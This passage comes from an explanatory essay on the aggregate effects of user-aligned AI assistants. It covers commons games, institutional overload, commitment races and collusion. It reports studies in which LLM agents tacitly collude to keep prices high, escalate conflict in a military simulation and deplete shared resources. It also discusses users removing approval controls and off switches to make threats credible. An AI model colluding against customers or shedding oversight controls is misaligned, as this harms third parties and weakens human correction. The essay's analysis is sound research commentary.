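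| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Payoff, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Payoff, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

With groups of 64, Selfish users took over in every game. The Collective attitude had a better chance in small groups because some consisted entirely of Collective users, who earned a lot and attracted imitators. If half of all users are Collective, one in 16 groups of four will be entirely Collective, and practically no groups of 64 will be.

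The incentive to contribute was also weaker in larger groups. Because the multiplier stayed at 2, each unit contributed to the public good returned 0.5 to the contributor in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. The collapse in the larger groups therefore partly reflects this much weaker incentive. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that models generally cooperated more in a public-goods game as the multiplier rose, in both English and Vietnamese. Still, weak private incentives to contribute are common in large populations, as when one driver who stays at home does very little to shorten a traffic jam.

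Willis and colleagues present their results as signs of risk rather than forecasts. They used small models at low reasoning effort, and no model could revise its program during play. The simulated users had no brand loyalty, could see how well others were doing, and could switch freely.

Imitation doesn't always favour selfishness. In a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, agents could donate to one another, and the more successful half of each generation survived to advise the next. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) reports that cooperation rose over ten generations among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell with GPT-4o and did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that the changes came from how the models tend to write new strategies rather than from the survival of the successful agents.

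### Worse than flipping coins

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) studies a resource that can serve only C agents at a time, such as a battery or a wireless channel. In each round, N agents decide separately whether to request a unit. An agent gains a point if it requests a unit and total demand is within capacity, or if it holds back and the others overload the system. Otherwise it loses a point. The game is based on W. Brian Arthur's 1994 puzzle about a bar that is worth visiting only when it isn't crowded.

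The study had 43 runs, each with three or four agents and 30 to 100 rounds. With four agents and room for two, larger models (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5 per cent of rounds, and smaller models from the same three companies in 53.8 per cent. If all four agents had flipped coins, three or more would have made a request in 31.25 per cent of rounds on average. Mori and Johnson warn that the runs with larger and smaller models may have differed in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence that larger models do worse.

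Flipping coins works better for the group, but a self-interested agent would not stick to it. If the other three flip coins, an agent that always requests a unit scores in half of the rounds, while one that also flips a coin scores in fewer than a third. So each agent has a reason to request more often. This stops paying when each requests with a probability p of about 0.65, where

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³

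The left side is the chance that at most one of the other three makes a request, in which case requesting wins. The right side is the chance that all three do, in which case holding back wins. In this equilibrium the system overloads about 57 per cent of the time, and each agent scores in 28 per cent of rounds, fewer than if every agent had flipped a coin. The smaller models came close to that overload rate, so they didn't necessarily reason badly and may have been in the shopkeepers' position. The larger models overloaded the system even more often than agents in this equilibrium would.

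Mori and Johnson also report that three "tribes" emerged among their 154 agents. Aggressive agents (27.3 per cent) requested a unit in 59 per cent of rounds and were the most successful. Conservative agents (24.7 per cent) requested one in 20 per cent of rounds, and their longest stretch without a unit averaged more than 73 rounds. Opportunistic agents (48.1 per cent) requested one in 85 per cent of rounds but seldom got it, because the system was usually overloaded.

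The word "tribe" overstates how connected the agents were. They could not communicate, and most of the 154 never met, since each run had only three or four. The researchers grouped agents from all the runs by behaviour, using a statistical method that they had set to find three groups. The personality prompts they gave the agents partly explain the result. For example, 73 per cent of agents with an "optimist" prompt fell into the Opportunistic group. When three agents competed for one unit, they overloaded the system in 89 per cent of rounds if all were optimists and in 25 per cent if all were risk-averse. A deployer who picked a cheerful default personality could therefore also make its assistants more likely to overload a shared system.

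### How much a deployer can learn from C/N

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) varied the capacity available to seven agents. The agents ran on models, such as GPT-2, small enough to run inside a car or a medical device without an internet connection. Each model predicted the next number in a series of past demand figures rather than reasoning in words, and a separate program turned the prediction into a probability of requesting a unit.

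Johnson compared five populations of agents. In the simplest, agents flipped weighted coins. The most sophisticated combined different models that learned from their results, and one of these populations also formed groups. The best population depended on the ratio of capacity to agents, C/N. The weighted coins overloaded the system least when C/N was below about 0.5, while the sophisticated populations did best above that, with almost no overload when capacity was plentiful. The crossover came at a similar ratio with 11 and 15 agents. In Johnson's example, a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations (C/N = 0.29) should run identical cheap software, but with five stations (0.71) it should invest in diverse models that learn.

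Simplicity had an advantage under scarcity partly because of the design. Johnson weighted the coins at exactly C/N, so that average demand equalled capacity, and none of the other populations started with that value. Johnson also added the mechanism that produced the groups, again called tribes. It lowered overload when capacity was scarce by limiting how many agents moved together, but the paper leaves open whether agents would form such groups without it.

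Johnson describes C/N as "knowable before any AI-agent ships". If that is right, a per-deployment checklist could catch some aggregate effects by adding a question about C/N. A hospital that connects seven monitors and pumps to one wireless channel knows both numbers and can choose the software for all seven devices. It would then be checking the whole ward, which it can do because it controls everything there.

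The deployer of an assistant rarely has that advantage, because N includes other companies' assistants. Counting assistants can also mislead. In the town, C/N was 400/300, or 1.33, so there seemed to be enough tables. But when every assistant requested three tables, requests rose to 900 and the ratio of tables to requests fell to 0.44. Counting agents is enough in Johnson's game because each can request only one unit. *Draining the Energy Commons* instead looks for the point at which demand exceeds what the reserve can yield. Demand depends on how all the assistants behave, so a deployer can't determine it before launch.

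### Telling assistants to protect what they share

Developers could instead instruct assistants to look after shared resources. GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a widely used test of how LLM agents do this. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a version in which agents harvest from a pool of up to 100 units, such as fish in a lake, for at most 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles, up to 100, and the pool collapses if it falls below 5.

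Five agents that take 10 units each leave 50 in the pool, which double to 100, so they can continue for all 12 rounds and collect 120 each. If they take 12 each, the pool shrinks to 80 after one round and 40 after two, and they empty it in the third. They then end with 32 each on average, almost three quarters less than if they had taken 10 per round.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of models sustained the resource in the original study, and that the rest failed mostly because they did not reason about the long-term consequences of what they took. Larger closed models lasted longer, according to *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026). These failures differ from the shopkeepers' problem because each agent's goal was to maximise its own harvest over the long run, and emptying the lake in three rounds served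 nobody, including the agent that took the most. Better reasoning or a reminder could help with that. GovSim can include a reminder that tells an agent what would happen to the pool if everyone took as much as it plans to. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* also describes work from 2025 in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences managed a shared resource better than short-sighted ones.

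The best evidence that instructions can help comes from Willis and colleagues. In their common-pool game, groups using only Collective strategies from Claude or GPT earned high payoffs at every size, up to 256 players, although the players could not talk to one another. So assistants that belong to strangers might preserve a shared resource if they all had suitable instructions. The model still matters, because Gemini's Collective strategies did well in groups of four but reached only half of the payoff scale in groups of 64. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) found that whether agents behaved selfishly or altruistically depended on the model and did not change across the prompts it tested.

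Another idea is to tell an agent that its partner is similar to it, since the agent may then expect the partner to make the same choice. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that this could get models to cooperate in two-player games, but that cooperation became very difficult to achieve with more players.

Instructions also work only if users choose to keep them. In the simulation with 512 users, anyone could have kept the Collective attitude, but in large groups most users ended up with the Selfish one.

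### Mediators, contracts and cheaper bargaining

Another approach is to change the game so that cooperating serves each user's interest. Suppose the four shopkeepers' assistants can hand their decisions to a mediator, a program with a published rule. If all four do, the mediator contributes everyone's £10. Otherwise it contributes nothing, and the shops whose assistants used it keep their £10. If the other three assistants join, the fourth gets its shop £16 by joining and £10 by staying out, so a user-aligned assistant will join.

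A contract can have the same effect. Suppose the four shops agree that any shop keeping its £10 must pay £3 to each of the others. A lone defector's total then falls from £22 to £13, below the £16 it would get by contributing.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested contracts, mediation, repeated play and reputations on six models in four dilemmas. Without any of these mechanisms, the models consistently defected. Contracts and mediation produced the most cooperation. Repeated play worked far less well when partners kept changing, as they would among millions of assistants. They also simulated populations in which the more successful models spread, and under these mechanisms that pressure made cooperation more common. A similar pressure had favoured selfishness in Willis and colleagues' large groups, which had no such mechanisms, so the effect of competition on assistants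 depends heavily on the rules under which they compete.

Traffic is a natural use for a mediator. Suppose 60 drivers can take a long road that always takes 60 minutes, or a short one that takes one minute for every car on it. If they all choose the short road, it also takes 60 minutes, and no driver gains by switching. A routing service that sends 30 cars each way cuts the average to 45 minutes, and it can rotate who gets the short road. Gabriel and colleagues suggest that users might volunteer the information needed for such routing, or for scheduling household appliances to run when green electricity is plentiful. But a driver assigned to the long road could arrive in 31 minutes by ignoring the advice, and a purely user-aligned assistant would recommend doing so, so the service needs some way to exclude drivers who do this.

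Assistants might also make bargaining easier. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people affected by an externality could pay those responsible to stop. This is often impractical because too many people would have to negotiate. The number of pairs rises from six among four shopkeepers to 44,850 among the town's 300 parties. Assistants could hold that many conversations while their users slept. Gabriel and colleagues think assistants could explore far more possible agreements than people can face to face, including on trade and carbon credits.

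Cheaper negotiation would not remove the incentive to hold out. If the fourth shop refuses to sign, the other three still do better by contributing, because they get £12 each rather than £10. The fourth then gets £22, so every assistant has a reason to be the one that refuses. The mediator prevents this only if it contributes nothing unless all four sign, even though that costs the three willing shops £2 each. With a million participants, a rule that requires everyone to join would almost never take effect.

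Agents that can negotiate and propose rules may still fail to adopt them. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents sharing a fishery discussed rules, wrote them as short programs and voted on them. In one version, the fishery could not support all five through harvesting alone. The agents readily drafted rules that would have saved the group by removing members, but almost never passed them.

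## Institutions overloaded by requests that cost no effort

Staff time is a shared resource too. Every complaint that a council's complaints office reads takes up time that its staff could have spent on somebody else's. Suppose the office can handle 100 cases a day and receives 90. In the simplest queueing model, cases arrive at random, take varying amounts of time and wait in a single line. The average time from a case's arrival to its completion is then

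W = 1/(μ − λ)

where μ is the number of cases the office can handle in a day and λ is the number it receives. Here W = 1/(100 − 90), or 0.1 day. If assistants raise the number of complaints by 8 per cent, to 97.2 a day, W rises to 1/2.8, or 0.36 day. A 12 per cent rise brings in 100.8 a day, which is more than the office can handle, so the backlog grows without limit.

The wait more than triples after an 8 per cent rise because the office has lost most of its slack. When it had room for ten extra cases a day, it soon caught up after a busy morning. Now it has room for only 2.8, so the next rush often arrives before the staff have dealt with the last one.

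The backlog grows slowly when complaints only just exceed the limit. An excess of 0.8 cases a day adds about 200 cases over a working year of 250 days, which take two days to clear. But if complaints double to 180 a day, the backlog reaches 20,000 by the end of the year, and a new complaint waits 200 working days. Each user still has little reason to hold back, because most of the delay that a complaint causes falls on other people.

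### What the effort used to do

Many institutions have relied on effort to keep requests down. Someone who considers only their own interest will apply for something if

p × V > c

where p is their chance of success, V is what success is worth to them and c is the cost of applying. Suppose a software project pays £500 for each report of a real security flaw, and a report takes £50 worth of work. Sending one pays only for people with more than a 10 per cent chance of being right. If an assistant cuts the cost to £1, it pays for anyone whose chance is better than one in 500. The project then receives more reports, and a smaller share of them are real. Nobody has to be dishonest for this to happen. A user-aligned assistant would send a report with a 2 per cent chance of success, since that is worth £10 to its user.

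Effort can also carry information, an idea that the economist Michael Spence applied to the labour market in 1973. Suppose 100 people apply for a job and 20 of them are well suited to it. Those 20 understand the work and can write a letter about the employer's project in 15 minutes. The other 80 would need two hours and don't bother, so the employer can find the suitable applicants by looking for letters about the project. Once assistants write such letters for everyone, the letters may be better than before, but picking a person with a tailored letter is no better than picking at random. A letter also used to show interest in the job, as Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter* points out, but an assistant can express the same interest in 200 jobs.

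This argument assumes that assistants help unsuitable applicants catch up with suitable ones. The economist Bo Cowgill, discussing his research in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, says that under some conditions generative AI instead makes differences in skill easier to see. That could happen if skilled programmers used it to build working prototypes to attach to their applications, while less skilled programmers couldn't tell whether theirs worked.

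### Job applications

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested the signalling argument with data from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and workers apply with a written proposal and a price. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs, which attracted 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. They compared applications from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, from 0 to 18.

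| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications the employer seriously considered (estimate) | 12 | 17 |
| Average score for the proposal | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut with the same effect as a better proposal | $26 | $15 |
| Price cut with the same effect as a better reputation | $28 | $46 |

In the last two rows, "better" means one standard deviation higher. The scores and price cuts for the later period come from jobs posted after 26 March 2024.

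Proposals improved, but employers were right to give them less weight. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal tended to score higher, and those who scored higher were more likely to complete the job successfully if hired. Afterwards, the score no longer predicted success. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower.

The comparison has no control group, so other changes may explain part of the rise in applications. For instance, the number of workers applying rose from 92,000 in the earlier period to 134,000 in the later one. The market also kept working. The share of jobs that employers filled fell by only 3 per cent, and the completion rate by 1 per cent.

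To estimate who gains and who loses, Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which proposals carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often, while the total benefit to workers and employers fell by just 1 per cent. The simulation's assumption is more extreme than what happened on the website, where a better proposal was still worth $15.

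Using the tool could still help an individual worker. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) compared workers who had access to the website's AI tool with those who did not, before and after its launch. Access made proposals more tailored and employers more likely to reply. Weaker writers' proposals improved most. *Labor market signals* (2026) also found that language models helped weaker applicants most, but the improvements were mainly in standard parts of the letter and did not lead to more interviews. When recruiters learned that applicants were using such models, they placed more value on good letters written by people.

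### Lawsuits without a lawyer

In the United States, people can bring a civil case in federal court without a lawyer, but writing the complaint is difficult. For about two decades, people representing themselves accounted for a steady 11 per cent of civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that this share reached 16.8 per cent in the 2025 financial year, with 41,490 such cases compared with an average of 23,210 a year before 2023.

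The timing of the rise and the types of case involved both suggest that AI caused it. The rise was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and foreclosure, where writing the complaint is a large part of the work, and was almost absent from areas such as patent law. Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints, including some by lawyers. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022, and 18 per cent of those from early 2026. They don't claim to have proved that AI caused the rise, because everyone gained access to it at once, so there was no comparison group.

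Federal courts so far show no sign of a growing queue, although they can't add judges without Congress. The share of self-represented cases that finished within 180 days stayed in its pre-pandemic range. But the courts had more to process. By the second quarter of 2025, the number of motions, responses, orders and other entries from self-represented cases in their first 180 days had risen by 158 per cent per court. These cases averaged 23.3 entries each, up from 16.9, and the average for cases with lawyers also rose. The courts may have had spare capacity, or judges may now spend less time on each document, but we can't tell which from how long cases take.

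Evidence on the quality of the new cases is mixed. Shah and Levy found little change in how self-represented cases ended. Judges dismissed 60 per cent of those resolved within 180 days before AI and 63 per cent afterwards. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, compared recent complaints that looked AI-written with others from the same period, in two large categories of case. Judges dismissed 61.1 per cent of the complaints that looked AI-written and 53.6 per cent of the others. The two findings are compatible. Cohen-Sasson estimates that about 14 per cent of freely written complaints show signs of AI, so dismissing those 7.5 percentage points more often would raise the overall dismissal rate by only about one point.

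A larger caseload can also mean that more people are getting a hearing. Zhong, a software engineering manager who speaks English as a second language and has no legal training, worked with his son to draft and file complaints using AI. He called it "a game changer" in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. In Law & Inequality's *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs*, a lawyer describes more filings that looked professional but were legally unsound, but also says that these tools can determine whether a person is heard at all.

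Some data support these anecdotes. Cohen-Sasson found that the complaints that looked AI-written came disproportionately from people with no earlier case in the sample. In Shah and Levy's data, settlements within 180 days rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900, so some of the additional plaintiffs probably obtained something. It is less clear how many of them were too poor to hire a lawyer. Cohen-Sasson notes that the surge doesn't correspond closely to the groups with the least money.

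### Bug reports, from spam to real flaws

The software project curl, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, began paying rewards for reports of security flaws in 2019. The programme helped to find 87 flaws, according to CoClaw. By early July 2025, only about 5 per cent of that year's reports had been genuine. Each report typically took three or four of the security team's seven members between 30 minutes and three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, or about 30 to 240 hours for every real flaw.

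Much of this was close to spam, sent by people who wanted a reward and hadn't checked what an AI system had written for them. LWN reported that the maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, tried several barriers. He asked submitters to say whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could return under new accounts. He also tried public shaming, which helped only a little. At the end of January 2026 the project stopped paying rewards.

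In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that junk reports were no longer a problem but that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. According to daily.dev's summary of his post, also titled *High-Quality Chaos*, the share that proved genuine was back to about 15 or 16 per cent, and nearly all reports showed signs of AI assistance. Ending the rewards had cut V in the formula, but AI systems were also improving, which would raise p, so we can't tell how much of the change came from ending the rewards.

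With twice as many reports and three times the share genuine, there are about six times as many real flaws to fix. In May, Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg as saying that reports averaged more than one a day and were typically long and detailed, and that he was working more than ever. A better spam filter would not solve this problem. People who use curl benefit when somebody finds a real flaw, but a small team has to do the checking and fixing.

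This is one project's experience, not a controlled study. Shah and Levy recount an earlier anecdote about the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld, which received five times its usual number of submissions in February 2023 and temporarily shut down.

### Twice as much code to review

An institution can also use AI to handle the requests it receives. If the complaints office received twice as many cases but could also handle twice as many, the wait W would be 1/(200 − 180), or 0.05 day, half the original.

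*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally check before accepting. By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 44.3 a month, 2.09 times the earlier figure. The share that the company accepted stayed roughly flat, as did the share of changes that it later had to reverse, so the extra volume did no visible harm on those measures.

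The company managed this partly by having people review less. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.

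He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out slower damage. Their measures would miss undiscovered defects and code that is becoming harder to maintain. The company is also a favourable case, because it employs both the people who write the code and the people who review it. If review takes too much time, the company can ask its developers to write less. Courts and open-source projects have no such control over the outsiders who submit filings and code.

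Open-source projects also seem to respond by reviewing less. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from people with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for code written without AI. When reviewers do engage, AI-written code can take longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of human review. The paper found no such increase at the researchers' own company, although AI-written changes there took about 20 per cent longer to get from a first human review to acceptance.

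These coding agents are the closest example here of assistants that act for a user. The evidence from hiring and the courts mostly concerns people who used AI to write something and then sent it themselves. An assistant that finds jobs and applies overnight would remove the effort of sending, too. None of these studies covers academic peer review or complaints to public bodies. Similar overload could happen there, but establishing that would require separate evidence.

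### Who pays for new barriers

An overloaded office may try to reduce requests by making them take more effort. Suppose a council replaces its one-page complaint form with a ten-page one. A resident with an AI assistant spends two minutes on the form, while a resident without an assistant spends three hours. The longer form mainly deters people without assistants, including some with serious complaints. The council also can't reliably judge how much a complaint matters to someone by the effort they put in, as it once could, because that effort may only reflect a lack of help.

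Charging money works differently, because an assistant can't lower a fee. The project offering the £500 reward could require a £50 deposit with each report and refund it if the flaw is real. Someone with a 2 per cent chance of being right would then expect to gain £10 in rewards and lose £49 in deposits, so they wouldn't send the report. Someone with an 80 per cent chance would expect to gain £400 and lose £10. The deposit would keep out most of the junk, but also anyone who couldn't spare £50. The federal courts already charge $405 to file a case, which may be one reason their caseload hasn't risen further.

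Institutions can also rely more on what they already know about people. On Freelancer.com, the value of a better reputation rose from $28 to $46, while the value of a better proposal fell. This helps established workers but hurts newcomers, who have no record and can no longer make up for it with a careful proposal. Ending curl's rewards similarly hurt honest researchers, who lost the chance of payment along with the people who had sent junk.

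### Defences staffed for human attackers

The queueing formula also applies to the balance between offence and defence, since security teams rely on attacks arriving at a human volume. Here λ is the rate of attacks and μ is the rate at which the team can investigate them. If assistants multiply attacks while each investigation still takes a person an hour, the team falls behind. Shavit and colleagues say the shift could instead favour defenders, and they think the net effect in any field is very hard to predict. They add that the assistants themselves may become new targets.

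A long queue may discourage someone with a weak complaint, but it helps an attacker, because an overloaded security team is more likely to miss the attack that matters. Delay also does more harm, since an intruder may do the damage before the team responds, whereas a late reply to a job applicant is a nuisance.

Shavit and colleagues recommend watching for defences whose assumptions no longer hold and investing in technology that favours defenders. The AI that people use to find and report flaws in curl is partly an example of such technology, since it helps them find flaws that an attacker might otherwise have found first. But attackers can exploit a flaw until maintainers fix it and users install the new version, so finding flaws faster helps only as far as maintainers can keep up.

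## Assistants that bargain, collude and set off runaway reactions

Rita and Robert want to eat together tonight, and each has asked an assistant to find a restaurant. Rita loves Japanese food, Robert prefers Italian, and the town's only restaurants are a sushi bar and a pizzeria. Gabriel and colleagues use this example to introduce the problems that arise when assistants with different users have to settle something. The assistants could roll dice, or choose sushi tonight and pizza next time. One could try to persuade the other, or the faster assistant could book a table first and insist on it.

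Suppose Rita's and Robert's assistants each choose a restaurant for the evening. An evening together is worth 3 to Rita if they eat sushi and 2 if they eat pizza, the values are reversed for Robert, and an evening apart is worth 0 to both. Meeting at the sushi bar and meeting at the pizzeria are both equilibria. If the assistants can't communicate, there is also an equilibrium in which each picks its own user's favourite three times in five. Rita and Robert then meet only 48 per cent of the time, and the evening is worth 1.2 to each on average, less than the 2 that either would get by agreeing to the other's favourite. If the assistants instead chose the restaurant by a coin toss that both could see, each user would get 2.5 on average.

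Gabriel and colleagues divide the assistants' task into four parts. Understanding means working out what each person wants and what the other assistant is likely to do, perhaps from incomplete information. Communication means deciding what to reveal, how hard to persuade and how to keep the user informed. Commitment means binding itself to a choice in advance and making the other side believe it. Institutions are conventions and rules, such as taking turns, that assistants can rely on and may sometimes help to change.

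Better communication won't prevent every failed bargain, because an assistant may have good reason to keep something private. Suppose Rita's assistant is selling her old bicycle, which is worth £40 to her. Robert would pay up to either £60 or £100, with equal probability, and his assistant won't reveal which. Rita's assistant can make one final offer. Asking for £60 gains her £20 for certain, while asking for £100 gains her £60 half the time, or £30 on average. A user-aligned assistant therefore asks for £100, and half the time there is no sale, although both people would have gained from a price of £50. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that such failures come from incentives rather than a lack of ability, so more capable models may not remove them.

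### Committing first

Now suppose Rita's assistant pays a non-refundable deposit at the sushi bar and tells Robert's assistant. Robert can eat sushi with Rita, worth 2 to him, or pizza alone, worth 0. A user-aligned assistant will send him to the sushi bar, which gives Rita her payoff of 3.

The classic example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. The table shows one driver's payoff.

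| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| This driver swerves | 0 | −1 |
| This driver goes straight | 1 | −10 |

A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve. The other driver must then choose between swerving (−1) and crashing (−10), and swerves. An assistant could commit itself in the same way with a deposit, or with a program that rejects every offer but one. Gabriel and colleagues conclude that the most successful assistants, from their users' point of view, will be those that commit fastest and most firmly.

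If every developer builds such an assistant, the advantage disappears. Suppose that two equally fast assistants meet, and each is first half the time. In a fraction q of encounters, though, both commit before either learns what the other has done, and they crash. On average each user gets

(1 − q) × (½ × 1 + ½ × (−1)) + q × (−10) = −10q

If q is 5 per cent, that is −0.5, compared with 0 if both had swerved without committing. But a user whose assistant waits while the other commits gets −1. As long as q is below 10 per cent, each user is therefore better off with a fast assistant, whatever the other user has. When both have one, though, both are worse off than if neither did. Hammond and colleagues call this a "commitment race".

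How much this matters depends on what the assistants are deciding. If Rita and Robert are friends choosing a restaurant, the harm is small, although Robert may come to trust Rita less without either of them realising that the assistants caused it. Gabriel and colleagues would be much more worried if Rita and Robert were elected representatives who let their assistants divide public money between education and social care.

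A commitment is believable only if backing out is impossible or carries a penalty. If Rita can cancel her booking free of charge, Robert's assistant has a reason to hold out for pizza. The controls that OpenAI recommends, such as requiring the user's approval and providing an off switch, therefore make an assistant's threats less credible. This is good when the threat is coercive, but it also gives users who want to win a reason to remove the controls. Hammond and colleagues give an extreme example from the Cold War. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leaders could no longer order one, which made the threat of retaliation more convincing but left little chance to correct a mistake.

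Commitment can also secure cooperation. Suppose the street from the lighting example has only two shops. Each ends with £16 if both contribute their £10, and with £10 if neither does. A shop that keeps its money when the other contributes ends with £18. Their assistants exchange programs, and each program reads the other and contributes only if the two are identical. If one assistant changed its program to keep the money, the other program would keep its money too, and the first shop would get £10 instead of £16. The two programs therefore form an equilibrium of a kind that Moshe Tennenholtz described in 2004.

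Unlike a person's mind, a program's code can be opened for inspection in this way. But a language model's behaviour is much harder to read than a short program, so an assistant would have to hand the decision to a program that both sides could check. Hammond and colleagues say this sort of mutual transparency has no practical applications yet. They also suggest that AI systems could commit to erasing private information, which people can't do reliably. Robert's assistant could then use Rita's preferences to choose a restaurant without Robert learning them.

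### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways groups of agents fail. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal choose actions that don't fit together. Conflict happens when agents with different goals end up with a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for anyone. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as two shops keeping their prices high.

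Researchers demonstrated miscoordination with an experiment on emergency vehicles. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the United States rule that drivers move to the right to let an ambulance pass, and another on an Indian convention of moving to the left. When the two had to clear a path together, they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each model followed its own convention correctly and could have passed a test alongside models trained on the same one. Assistants could fail in the same way even over a dinner invitation, if one expects the host to confirm and the other expects the guest to.

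Agents can also develop conventions that nobody designed. Suppose some assistants write dates with the day first and the rest with the month first. In each round, every assistant looks at three others at random and adopts the format that most of them use. If a share x of a large population puts the day first, the share in the next round is

3x² − 2x³

A format that starts with a 55 per cent share reaches 61 per cent after two rounds and 98 per cent after seven. If it had started at 45 per cent, the other format would have won. This is an emergent effect because nothing in a single assistant determines which format will win.

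Hammond and colleagues describe 2020 work by Köster and colleagues in which simpler agents that learn by trial and error established conventions and switched between them, even when this somewhat hindered their own objectives. Language models also respond to one another, and *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* describes populations in which the pressure to conform had harmful results. Assistants could settle on a useful convention, such as a shared date format, or just as easily on a harmful one, such as booking three tables.

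Rita and Robert are in conflict if they end up eating separately, because both would have been better off eating together at either restaurant. Hammond and colleagues give a more serious example, a military simulation by Rivera and colleagues in which language models controlled eight countries. All five models in the study escalated in some way, even when they had peaceful alternatives.

The report also lists seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. Rita's bicycle sale failed because of an information asymmetry: one side knew something the other didn't. The game of chicken showed a problem of commitment and trust. Network effects arise when a small change in the agents or their connections alters how the whole group behaves. Selection pressures arise when training or competition favours undesirable traits. Destabilising dynamics are feedback loops that can develop among agents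 that adapt to one another. Emergent agency means that a group acquires goals or abilities its members lack. The last factor, multi-agent security, covers the new opportunities for attack that groups of agents create.

### High prices without an agreement

Sellers can collude without meeting in secret. Suppose two online shops sell similar headphones that cost each shop £30 a pair. A shop that charges £p while its rival charges £r sells 90 − 2p + r pairs a day. The table shows its daily profit at two possible prices.

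| | Rival charges £50 | Rival charges £60 |
|---|---|---|
| This shop charges £50 | £800 | £1,000 |
| This shop charges £60 | £600 | £900 |

If the shops competed for only one day, both would charge £50. Neither could then gain by choosing any other price, so £50 is the competitive price.

When they compete every day, a pricing program also has to consider how its rival will respond. Suppose both charge £60, and one program thinks about cutting its price to £50. That would earn an extra £100 today. But if the rival then charges £50 for good, the shop will make £800 instead of £900 on every later day. Let δ be what £1 of tomorrow's profit is worth to the program today. Keeping the price at £60 pays if

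900/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,000 + 800δ/(1 − δ)

which is true when δ is at least 0.5. Two patient programs can therefore both charge £60, although neither has contacted the other and each maximises only its own shop's profit. Economists call this tacit collusion. Both programs are user-aligned, and the customers pay 20 per cent more.

This shows that a high price can last, but not that language models will find it. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used a similar model to predict when collusion would break down and tested the predictions in a simulated market. The sellers were agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Each period, every agent set a price and saw its own sales and profit, without knowing the demand formula. "Patient" agents were prompted to maximise profit over a long period, and "myopic" agents to consider only the short term.

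| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two myopic agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient and one myopic agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one on a larger model | 21% |
| One patient agent and one simpler learning program | 2% to 8% |

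Collusion was strongest among a few similar sellers. Three agents took longer than two to settle on a price, but reached one further above the competitive level. Collusion never developed among five. Differences between sellers usually weakened collusion, because an impatient seller has more reason to cut its price, and one that can't see its rival's past prices can't reliably punish a cut. A difference in model size didn't help customers, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

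The two patient agents emphasised avoiding a price war when they explained their prices, but Keppo and colleagues don't claim that this identifies the mechanism. An experiment by Fish and colleagues, described in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), gives stronger evidence of the mechanism. They inserted concerns about a price war into an agent's reasoning and reran the market from that point. Prices were significantly higher than in the original run, so the concern seems to have been part of the cause. Nobody had told these agents to collude, but small differences in the prompt substantially changed how far prices rose.

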